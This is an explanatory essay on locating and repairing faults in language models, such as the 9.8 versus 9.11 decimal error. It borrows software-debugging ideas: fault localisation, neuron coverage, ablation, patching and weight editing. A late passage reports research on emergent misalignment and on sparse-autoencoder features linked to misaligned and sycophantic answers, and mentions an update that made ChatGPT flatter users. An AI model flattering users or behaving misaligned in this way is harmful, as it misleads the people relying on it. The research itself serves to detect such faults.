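Transluce's linter has no such rules. Nobody has specified which concepts may be active while a model compares decimals, so a language model judges which labels look out of place. That judgment can be wrong if a label is inaccurate, or if a concept that looks irrelevant to a person is useful to the network. For example, neurons that first responded to dates might well have become part of how the model handles ordered numbers during training. Those neurons would look just as out of place when the model answered correctly.

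Software teams also track how often their linters are wrong. Google says it deploys only analysis tools with low false-positive rates and acts on feedback from the developers who receive the warnings. A developer can usually judge a warning by reading the line it refers to. Judging one of Monitor's warnings would require switching off the group of neurons and measuring the effect over many questions, as Transluce did for the Bible-verse neurons. What Transluce calls a linter is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for establishing a cause. Its warning was valuable here because it led to an intervention that removed nearly half the errors, but the evidence that these neurons contributed to the errors came from the intervention.

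### A repair in layer 10

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, started from the observation that the error depends on the prompt's format. The instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B always answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" incorrectly when the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", but always correctly when it was followed only by "Answer:". With its official chat format, the model failed in 95% of runs according to one passage of the paper and in all of them according to another.

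Sandoval then copied activations from a successful run into a failing one. Copying everything at a late layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention heads' output at layer 10 fixed the answer, but doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying activations from a failing run into a successful one also made it fail. At first glance, this result seems better than Transluce's, because the repair was complete and Sandoval could switch the error on as well as off.

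Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%, but this evidence is much weaker than it looks. All the trials used the same prompt at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks its most probable token, so each trial repeats the same calculation apart from tiny rounding differences. A thousand such trials provide little more evidence than one, and they don't show whether the result holds for other numbers.

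For other numbers, Sandoval tried five pairs:

| Pair | With "Q:" and "A:" | With "Answer:" | Layer 10 repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | right | worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not needed |
| 7.9 and 7.85 | right | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | unclear | failed |

The error appeared in two pairs, and the repair worked on one of them. Sandoval nevertheless describes the repair in one place as working whenever the error appears, and in another as working on four pairs out of five.

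The paper claims that in layer 10, only the even-numbered heads can compare numbers. Its statements about how many heads the repair needs contradict one another. According to the abstract, any eight even heads are enough and seven are too few. According to the introduction, all 32 heads are necessary and no smaller set has even a partial effect. A chart shows each even head succeeding by itself, while a table lists a single head as a complete failure.

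There is also no obvious reason for even-numbered heads to work differently from odd-numbered ones. An engineer could swap heads 0 and 1, along with their weights, and the model would give the same answers. If training had made 16 of the 32 heads suitable for comparing numbers, regardless of their numbering, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones is about one in 600 million. A mistake in the experiment is much more likely. Another reason for doubt is that Sandoval says each model in a wider survey ran ten times, but the survey lists error rates such as 95% and 85%, which ten runs can't produce.

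The copying is hard to interpret. Sandoval matched activations by position, but the two prompts have different lengths, and because one begins with "Q:", the same position holds different words in the two runs. The activations for "9.8" in one run may therefore have replaced those for a different word in the other. The paper also describes the intervention both as copying the heads' outputs and as copying their attention weights, which are different operations.

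Sandoval also used Monitor to look for neurons behind the error, and picked out eight in layers 7 to 15 that were more active in the chat format. Sandoval tried steering them towards their values in successful runs, but this didn't fix the answer. Most of the eight had nearly the same activations in successful and failed runs, so there was little to steer. This result is compatible with Transluce's, which came from switching off 500 neurons chosen by label.

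The finding that the error depends on format is worth keeping, because anyone with the model can check it by typing two prompts with the same numbers but different surrounding text. The surrounding text can prevent the error, whatever the model does wrong with 9.11.

### Numbers stored digit by digit

Sandoval suggests that the underlying cause is one that Levy and Geva identified in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). They noticed that when models get sums wrong, the answer tends to have one wrong digit instead of being slightly too high or too low. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to output 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit.

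Comparisons showed a similar pattern. Levy and Geva asked the model to compare pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds. If the model represented each number as a quantity, 121 and 122 should have been much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921.

To see how the model stores numbers, they trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from activations. Each probe maps the activations for a number to a point on a circle, where the digit t has the position:

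(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The digits sit 36 degrees apart, like the hours on a ten-hour clock. Levy and Geva recovered all the digits of a number correctly in Llama 3 8B 91% of the time with one probe per digit, but less than 1% of the time with a single probe for the whole number.

They also tested whether the model uses these circles. Turning a digit's position on its circle by 180 degrees should add 5 to the digit, so turning the tens digit should change 375 to 325. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", turned one digit at layer 3 and looked at the answer. The answer matched the prediction exactly in 10% to 15% of cases and was close in about half. The best alternative method was exact less than 1% of the time. So the circles affect the answer, but they can't be all that the model uses. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) supports the general idea with interventions on separate circuits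 for separate digit positions.

This doesn't yet explain why a model would judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and left fractions to later work. A model that stores digits separately could compare these decimals correctly by looking at the first digit after the point, where 8 is larger than 1. It would get the answer wrong only if it also treated the 11 after the point as the whole number eleven.

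*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the way models split text into tokens. In this explanation, a model with a single token for "11" compares it with the token for "8" and picks the larger number. Two findings suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The answer changes between Sandoval's formats even though the tokens for the numbers stay the same. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) also shows Qwen2.5-7B making the same mistake, with the written reason that .11 must be greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so a model can make this mistake without a token for 11, even if its written reasoning doesn't match its internal calculation.

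Models also encode more about quantity than the digit account suggests. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The instruction-following Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 55% of the time, but a probe on its activations identified the larger number 94.8% of the time. The activations often contained the right ranking when the model's answer was wrong. If the same is true of 9.8 and 9.11, better number storage wouldn't be enough to fix the error. However, Yuchi and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the information their probe found. They also report that models compared numbers in matching notation without errors, so their pairs or prompts must have been easier than Transluce's.

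### Whether the explanations conflict

Explanations based on neurons and on attention heads can both be right if the heads supply the neurons' input. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found this arrangement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it compares two-digit whole numbers. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two representations. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the numbers. Those in layer 14 mostly handle limited ranges of numbers, and those in layer 15 combine their results into a single answer.

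Hindupur and colleagues confirmed the link between the stages with a method they call patch-and-freeze. They copied the representation of the two numbers from one run into another, which changed the model's answer. When they repeated this while holding the twelve neurons at their old values, the copy had much less effect, so much of its influence must have passed through those neurons. The representation varied along straight lines according to the size of the numbers, which is closer to a quantity than to a set of digits. They say only that the model can compare numbers this way, and it may have other ways.

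A fault in Llama could have the same structure. The way the model stores numbers would make the error possible, the prompt's format would affect what the layer 10 heads pass on, and the Bible-verse neurons would push the comparison toward the wrong answer. Software engineers also often give several correct descriptions of one fault, such as a badly stored date, the service that forwarded it and the function that misread it. They can show that these descriptions concern the same fault by following the date through the code. No one has yet connected the three explanations of the decimal error, and they may describe separate weaknesses that happen to affect the same question.

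Patch-and-freeze could test whether the attention heads affect the answer through the Bible-verse neurons. Researchers would first collect hundreds of different pairs that Llama gets wrong in one format and right in another. They would repair the wrong answers by copying in the layer 10 attention outputs from the correct run, this time matching words instead of positions. Then they would repeat the repair with the Bible-verse neurons in later layers frozen at their values from the failing run. If the repair stopped working, the heads would be acting through those neurons, and Transluce and Sandoval would have found two stages of the same fault. If it worked as well as before, the two explanations would describe separate routes to the answer. As a control, the researchers would freeze an equally active set of neurons with other labels.

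A simpler test is to have Llama compare 9.8 and 9.75, which requires no access to the model's internals. If Llama reads decimals as verses or dates, it should make fewer mistakes on this pair, because the Bible has no verse 9:75 and September has no 75th day. If it treats the digits after the point as a whole number, it should do no better, since 75 is also greater than 8.

Sandoval's five pairs are a small step towards such a test, and they don't favour either idea. In every pair, the number with more digits is smaller, so a model that read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number would have got all five wrong. Two of the pairs, 8.7 and 8.12, and 3.4 and 3.25, also work as dates and as verses, but Llama got both right in the format that made it fail on 9.11. Its only two errors were on 9.11 and 10.11, which suggests that something about ".11" may be involved, though five pairs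 are far too few to establish that.

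## Finding the faulty component

Researchers proposed three different causes for the decimal error, and nobody has yet established which components were responsible. Software engineers call finding the faulty component fault localisation. They have well-studied methods for it, and researchers have tried several of them on neural networks.

### Scoring lines of code

One common method needs only a set of tests and a record of which lines of code each test ran. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are suspicious. The Ochiai score puts a number on this:

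score = F / √(T × E)

F is the number of failing tests that run the line, T is the total number of failing tests, and E is the number of tests that run the line, whether they pass or fail.

Suppose the shop's card service has 100 tests and 10 of them fail. A line that converts foreign currency runs in all 10 failing tests and in 5 passing ones, so it scores 10/√(10 × 15), or 0.82. A line that connects to the database also runs in all 10 failing tests, but it scores only 0.32 because it runs in all 90 passing tests too. An engineer would therefore read the currency line first.

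The score measures only a correlation, so the currency line may be correct and simply run just before the faulty one. Engineers can tolerate this because they can read a line and compare it with what the programmer intended.

### From lines to neurons

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied the Ochiai score and two similar formulas to neurons. A neuron counted as active if its activation was above a chosen threshold. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 images out of 100, and a neuron is active on 8 of those 10 and on 20 of the other 90. The neuron's Ochiai score is 8/√(10 × 28), or about 0.48.

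A neuron always produces a number, so its score depends on the threshold the researcher sets for counting it as active. With a lower threshold, the same neuron might count as active on all 10 failures and 60 of the successes, for a score of 0.38, while a higher threshold might reduce this to 5 failures and 2 successes, for a score of 0.60. Changing the threshold could therefore move the neuron from the middle of the list of suspects to the top, even though its activations are the same.

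Eniser and colleagues tested the method on small networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. They ranked the neurons, then slightly altered correctly classified images to raise the activations of the top-ranked ones. One digit network classified only 20% of the altered images correctly when the researchers targeted the ten most suspicious neurons by Ochiai score, compared with 75% when they targeted ten random neurons. Another formula, D*, worked on the digit networks but did no better than random selection on the photographs.

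These results show that increasing the activation of the suspicious neurons makes a network fail. Eniser and colleagues also conclude that the neurons' weights need more training, but they didn't retrain those weights to see whether the original mistakes went away. An engineer who suspected the currency line would correct it and run the ten failing tests again.

The formulas also disagree about which neurons to suspect. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Ochiai and another formula, Barinel, often flagged the same neurons, while a third, Tarantula, flagged different ones, particularly in the convolutional networks used for images. Formulas disagree on ordinary programs too, but software researchers can compare them on programs whose faulty line they already know, often because they put the fault there themselves. They can't make the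 same comparison on a neural network that misreads a digit, because nobody knows which neuron should rank first.

Fault localisation in neural networks is more like fault localisation in software when the fault lies in something a developer chose. *DeepLocalize* (2021) looks for mistakes in a network's structure by monitoring its behaviour at run time. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview by the research group that built the tool, explains that the tool records the values passing between layers during training and reports which layer or setting is at fault. A later tool from the group, DeepDiagnosis, checks for eight kinds of error and suggests a repair for each. A learning rate that is too high is a fault in the ordinary sense, because a developer chose it for a purpose it doesn't serve. These tools help much less with a network that trained normally but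 still treats 9.11 as bigger than 9.8.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers also record which lines run in order to judge their tests. Code coverage is the percentage of a program's lines that the tests run, and the tests can't catch a bug in a line they never run. Engineers learn little about a neural network from this measure, since almost any input runs all the code that performs the multiplications.

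*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digit images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. This suggested that a large test set could leave much of a network unexamined. Other researchers soon proposed variants of the measure and programs that generated tests to increase coverage.

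*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) soon raised doubts about coverage measures. It pointed out that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, turn up almost everywhere in the space that these measures divide into parts. A program that searches for high coverage may therefore find failures because it is searching for adversarial examples, and coverage may contribute nothing.

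Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generating 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and varying how strongly the generator favoured coverage. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of failures the tests caused, and 33 showed a negative one. Sets with higher coverage also tended to have less natural-looking images.

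Some of this may come from the design of the experiment. The generator had to fool the network and raise coverage at the same time, and pursuing one goal could interfere with the other. Even if that explains the result, it is still relevant to people who were already using coverage as a goal for generating tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call the measure useless, and they note that earlier work had found code coverage to be a poor predictor of how many defects a set of tests finds. A weakness of both measures is that they record what ran, not whether the result was right.

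Neuron coverage also depends on the threshold chosen for counting a neuron as covered. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. Other researchers tried to avoid a threshold by measuring how widely neurons' activations vary across the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower this measure, even though a larger set of tests can't cover less of the network. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with activations of 5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5.

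The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the total, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the result is 62.5 if the smaller activations come first and 100 if they come last. Kim and colleagues found that order could reduce the coverage of real test sets by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't know when to stop. Code coverage avoids these problems because programmers wrote a finite list of lines, and each line counts as covered once a test runs it.

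### Stopping a run and changing its state

Scores and coverage rely on watching a system. A programmer with a debugger can also intervene by pausing the program, changing a variable and letting it continue. Ablation and patching are the corresponding experiments on a network.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but a component may never output zero in normal use, so the network might fail merely because the value is unusual. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input.

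Patching copies activations from one run into another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers:

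tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring the activations brings the probability back to 0.46, the tracing effect is about 0.5, so those activations carry enough information to undo about half the damage.

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component, while this kind of patching tests whether the component carries enough information to restore an answer. The results can differ when two attention heads supply the same fact. Patching either head might restore the answer, but ablating only one might leave the answer unchanged.

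*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool for running such experiments on GPT-2. For each layer, it shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, along with the ten neurons that contribute most. For the prompt "This book is for", the early layers predict words such as "example" and "sale", and the final layers predict "anyone" and "beginners". The user can switch a neuron off, or switch it on by giving it the largest activation in its layer. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released in 2024, also let researchers switch off attention heads and the features of sparse autoencoders to find out why a small model had predicted one token rather than another.

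The neurons in LM-Debugger have identifiers such as L17D115, and users can name them. Geva and colleagues searched for neurons that promote words such as "software" and "engineer". GPT-2's most likely completions of "My wife is working as a" were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Switching on just two of those neurons changed the most likely completions to "software", "programmer" and "consultant".

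This changes a biased answer, but it doesn't reveal which neurons produced "nurse". The two software neurons may have had no part in it.

### Changing an answer without finding its cause

The same thing happens in ordinary programming. If the shop's website shows a wrong price because of a mistake in the database, a programmer can still correct it in the code that displays the page. The customer then sees the right price, but this doesn't prove that the display code was at fault.

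Researchers often reason this way about networks. They identify a component that seems to hold a fact or control a behaviour, edit it, and treat the expected change as confirmation. Hase and colleagues tested that reasoning on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to a fact. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, and repeated this at different layers. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

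In most layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero, and at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME is a hard test for tracing because its average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left few failures to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

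Hase and colleagues still think that tracing shows where a run carries the information, but that this can differ from where an edit would work best. Many layers might hold a given fact, and an edit to one of them can override what the others contribute.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) casts doubt on a localisation that looked well controlled. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness. Adding a simple vector to the output of those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and Wang and Veitch confirmed that the same treatment worked much less well on random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did as well as the original 16. They then edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits each worked as well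 as retraining the whole model to be truthful, and none of the five heads had stood out in the probes.

An edit trained on examples of truthful answers may create that behaviour in a place that previously had nothing to do with it. The result is therefore a strong argument against treating a successful edit as evidence of where a behaviour is located. It is a weaker argument against relying on ablation, which only removes a contribution. Transluce's experiment with the Bible-verse neurons was an ablation, so the objection largely doesn't apply to it.

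### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Ablation can mislead too, even in a device that people designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors, removed one at a time, and checked whether three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start.

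Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. A researcher who found a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong might conclude that it was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors make up simple circuits, such as ones that add two bits, and the games use those circuits in different ways. The experiment correctly found that Donkey Kong needs a certain transistor, but calling it a Donkey Kong transistor is wrong and wouldn't help predict whether a fourth game needs it. Similarly, a neuron that a model needs for comparing decimals may have a more general function.

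The chip's designers had given its parts specific functions, but removing transistors didn't reveal those functions. Someone with the circuit diagram could have identified the adder without breaking anything. Designed functions therefore help engineers mainly when they can read the design. Without it, they face some of the same difficulties as people who study neural networks.

Jonas and Kording also suggest that they learned so little from the experiment because a video game uses most of the processor at once. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, they write, removing transistors could have produced more meaningful results. Interpretability researchers can often narrow a test in this way by comparing two prompts that differ in a single word. They can also measure small changes in a token's probability, which is far more informative than checking whether a game starts. The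 chip experiment is therefore a better warning about studying broad behaviours, such as truthfulness, than about studying narrow ones, such as choosing "are" over "is".

### When other components compensate

Language models partly compensate for missing components, whereas a damaged chip doesn't compensate for a missing transistor. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's chosen token. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond.

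In a model with 7 billion parameters completing factual sentences, the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Ablating the attention heads in layer 18, for example, caused those in layer 20 to contribute more. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the chosen token, lowered it less after the ablation.

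Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the score for "baseball" in a sentence about a baseball player. When researchers ablate that layer, a later attention layer adds 0.8 points more and the feed-forward layers subtract 0.7 points less, so the score falls by only 0.5. Someone who relied on the ablation alone would think the layer had contributed a quarter of what it did.

McGrath and colleagues were surprised to see this compensation in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups. The compensation is only partial, and their detailed examples come from a few prompts. But across the whole dataset, the two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers.

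A website may also have a backup database that takes over when the main one fails. An engineer can switch off both to learn how much the site depends on its database, because whoever set up the backup documented it. In a neural network, researchers have to find the backups themselves, and the number of combinations they might ablate grows very quickly with the number of components.

Layers also counteract one another without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones.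 Strengthening or weakening one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the following layers remove the inappropriate ones. If so, it is harder to tell which layer caused a wrong answer. One layer might have added an inappropriate feature, or the next might have failed to remove it, and ablating either could change the answer. GPT-2, which many early interpretability studies used, lacked this correction, so conclusions about its individual layers may not carry over to newer models.

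### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Even without compensation, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A programmer could write XOR as "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A".

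The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They tested each one by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so without error. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates such as AND and OR, and accepted an interpretation only if it fitted the neurons' activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

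They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose behaviour matched each step. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm affected the output in the same way as the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. If the shop's program computed XOR, anyone could read the source code to see which version the programmer had written.

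A network for XOR is much simpler than a language model. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so few observations can rule out a wrong interpretation. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, but the number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four functions. Language models have far more neurons and also learn far more tasks, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also examined the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

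One answer is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique to be useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. An engineer who wants Llama to compare decimals correctly may accept any circuit that predicts the errors and allows a repair. This answer works less well for observability in the strict sense, because two circuits that make the same predictions on every test so far may make different ones on a new input, and the engineer would need to know which one the model follows.

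### Explanations that pass harder tests

These studies show that some tests are too easy to pass, but researchers found those weaknesses by running better tests. Wang and Veitch, for instance, overturned a plausible localisation by applying a stronger edit to random heads. Causal experiments can also reject explanations that looked convincing from the activations alone.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examines models that carry out intermediate steps in vectors, which they feed back in as input, instead of writing the steps out as text. Earlier researchers had decoded the vectors of one such model, Coconut, while it solved puzzles about paths through a graph. They saw what looked like a search along several paths at once and attributed it to the feedback. But a control model that Aswal and colleagues trained without any feedback showed the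 same pattern, and solved 95.4% of the puzzles compared with Coconut's 98.0%.

Removing the vectors from Coconut altogether barely changed its score on the graph puzzles, at 97.8%, but lowered its score on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%. Ablation could have missed a role for the vectors in the graph puzzles if other parts had compensated, but patching gave the same result. Restoring the vectors in a corrupted run recovered none of the original answer on the graph puzzles, while on arithmetic it recovered more than restoring any other part of the input. Because ablation and patching fail for different reasons, a finding supported by both is much more credible than one supported by either alone.

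Some localisations have also held up when other researchers used different methods. For example, Arora and colleagues found the same intermediate step through the state as in the Dallas result, using Llama's own neurons.

OpenAI has tried to locate a much broader fault called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad advice can start to behave badly in unrelated areas. It used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found what it calls a "misaligned persona" feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at features that weakened after such fine-tuning, and reports that several relate to helpful assistants and are causally linked to good behaviour.

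Both searches began by comparing activations before and after the fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain why this can miss the cause, since the features that change most need not be the ones that produce the bad answers. They used attribution instead, which requires only the faulty model. For a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, they collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one bad and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. For each feature, they estimated its contribution to an answer with a version of Monitor's attribution formula that measures activations from their average instead of from zero:

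attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā is the average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activations, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and each unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2 and on the good answer by 0.05. Its attribution is 0.6 for the bad answer and 0.15 for the good one, and its score is the difference, 0.45.

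Like the Ochiai score, this method ranks possible causes by comparing failures with successes. But it has two advantages over counting active neurons. It uses the size of each activation, so it needs no threshold, although researchers still have to choose what to average over. Both answers in a pair also come from the same prompt, so a feature that only reflects the prompt's topic should largely cancel out. The result is still only an approximation, as it is with Monitor's formula.

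Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore tested the 100 highest-scoring features by steering. They suppressed each one in the faulty model, or strengthened it in a well-behaved model, then generated new answers and had GPT-5 grade them. Many of the features changed the amount of bad behaviour in the expected direction. Fewer of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models did so, and their average effect was smaller. Because the answers were new, the experiment tested a prediction instead of fitting the same 35 pairs again.

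The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. They call it the "provocative" feature because it is most active in heated political writing. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model raised misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than strengthening any other feature they tested.

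The two faults may share a cause, as the researchers suggest. But the 53% and 40% come from strengthening the feature in models that didn't have the faults, so they measure what the feature can do rather than how much it contributed to the original bad answers. Strengthening it also makes a model write violent and extreme text, which a grader would probably mark as misaligned whatever caused the first fault. The more relevant experiment is to suppress the feature in each faulty model, compare the improvement with that from suppressing equally active features, and check whether a later feature takes over its role.

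## Repairing a model, and knowing what counts as a bug

Before engineers can repair a faulty component, they need to know what it should have been doing. To programmers, a bug is any behaviour "inconsistent with the specification", meaning the system's intended functionality (DeepMind, 2019). Suppose the specification requires the shop's currency function to convert an amount into pounds at that day's rate and round to the nearest penny. If the function returns £10.01 when the rule gives £10.00, it has a bug, even if its last million answers were right.

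Kästner, Kang and Apel, in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that engineers wouldn't accept an ordinary component that was correct on only 98% of inputs. When components have specifications, engineers can find the faulty one by checking which output violates its specification. The paper contrasts this with a captioning system made of three models, which described a photo of a cake made of nappies as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". One model had detected a blender with low confidence, another had written the implausible caption, and a third had picked it over the alternatives. All three did badly, but without specifications nobody could say which one to repair.

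### Whether a model can have a bug

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, advises developers to avoid the term "model bug". Developers can document a tax function by citing the section of the tax code it implements, but they can only document a transcription model as returning the words spoken in a recording, which doesn't settle when a transcript is good enough. They use machine learning because they can't write down the rule. Kästner therefore recommends asking whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose and designing the surrounding system to tolerate some wrong answers.

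This argument fits captions and transcripts better than it fits decimals. Arithmetic settles which of two numbers is larger, so it specifies the right answer for every pair. Even without a full specification, developers can write partial ones. Kästner describes invariants, which relate a model's answers to each other without defining the correct answer. For example, a model that looks for cancer should make the same prediction for a scan and a slightly cropped copy:

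f(x) = f(crop(x))

For decimal comparisons, an engineer could require the model to give the same answer when a user swaps the two numbers or writes 9.80 instead of 9.8. Llama's different answers in Sandoval's two prompt formats would violate a similar invariant. Kästner also concedes that complete specifications are rare in ordinary software, where engineers often work from vague descriptions.

Developers now also write standards for how a whole model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The Model Spec has a rule against sycophancy, so it seems reasonable to call the flattery a bug. People can still disagree about whether a particular answer is flattery, but they can refer to the written standard when they do.

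No such standard defines what a particular neuron or attention head in an ordinary trained network should do when, for example, a user asks about decimals. Engineers can therefore show that Llama's answer was wrong and that its answers improved without the Bible-verse neurons, but not that those neurons malfunctioned. They also can't test a repaired neuron separately, as a programmer would test a repaired function, so they have to test the whole model.

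### Why local repairs spread

A programmer who fixes the currency function leaves its interface (the inputs it accepts and the kind of output it returns) unchanged. Other parts of the program use the function only through that interface, which limits how far a mistake in the repair can spread. The programmer then reruns the tests that failed, followed by regression tests, which check that what worked before still works.

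Model developers have three main kinds of repair, listed here below the programmer's:

| Repair | What the engineer supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code | A corrected line | The same program with one function changed |
| Editing weights | A question, its subject and a new answer | A model with changed weights in one or a few layers |
| Steering | A direction or set of neurons, and a strength | The same weights, with different activations during each run |
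| Retraining | New examples or a reward | A model whose weights may have changed throughout |

Unlike the edit to the code, repairs to a model have no interface to contain their effects. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summed up the difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). In the models they described, which combine many input signals, adding, removing or altering one signal and retraining may change the weights on all the others.

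Corrections can do harm too. Suppose one signal has always been 10% too high. The model will have learned to compensate, so if another team fixes the signal without notice, the model's predictions get worse. Sculley and colleagues also describe chains of models in which each learns to correct the one before, which can lead to a deadlock where improving any single model makes the whole system less accurate.

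The same reasoning applies inside a network, although they didn't study edits to individual weights. Training adjusts all the layers together, so later layers may depend on the errors of earlier ones, and many layers do partly cancel what the previous layer added. Correcting an early layer may leave a later one compensating for an error that no longer exists.

### Editing a fact in the weights

ROME, the editing method from 2022, and many of its successors choose a weight matrix in a feed-forward layer and calculate a change to it. They usually pick the layer by causal tracing, although tracing turned out to be a poor guide to where edits work best. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the general form of the calculation. For a single fact, it finds the change Δ that minimises:

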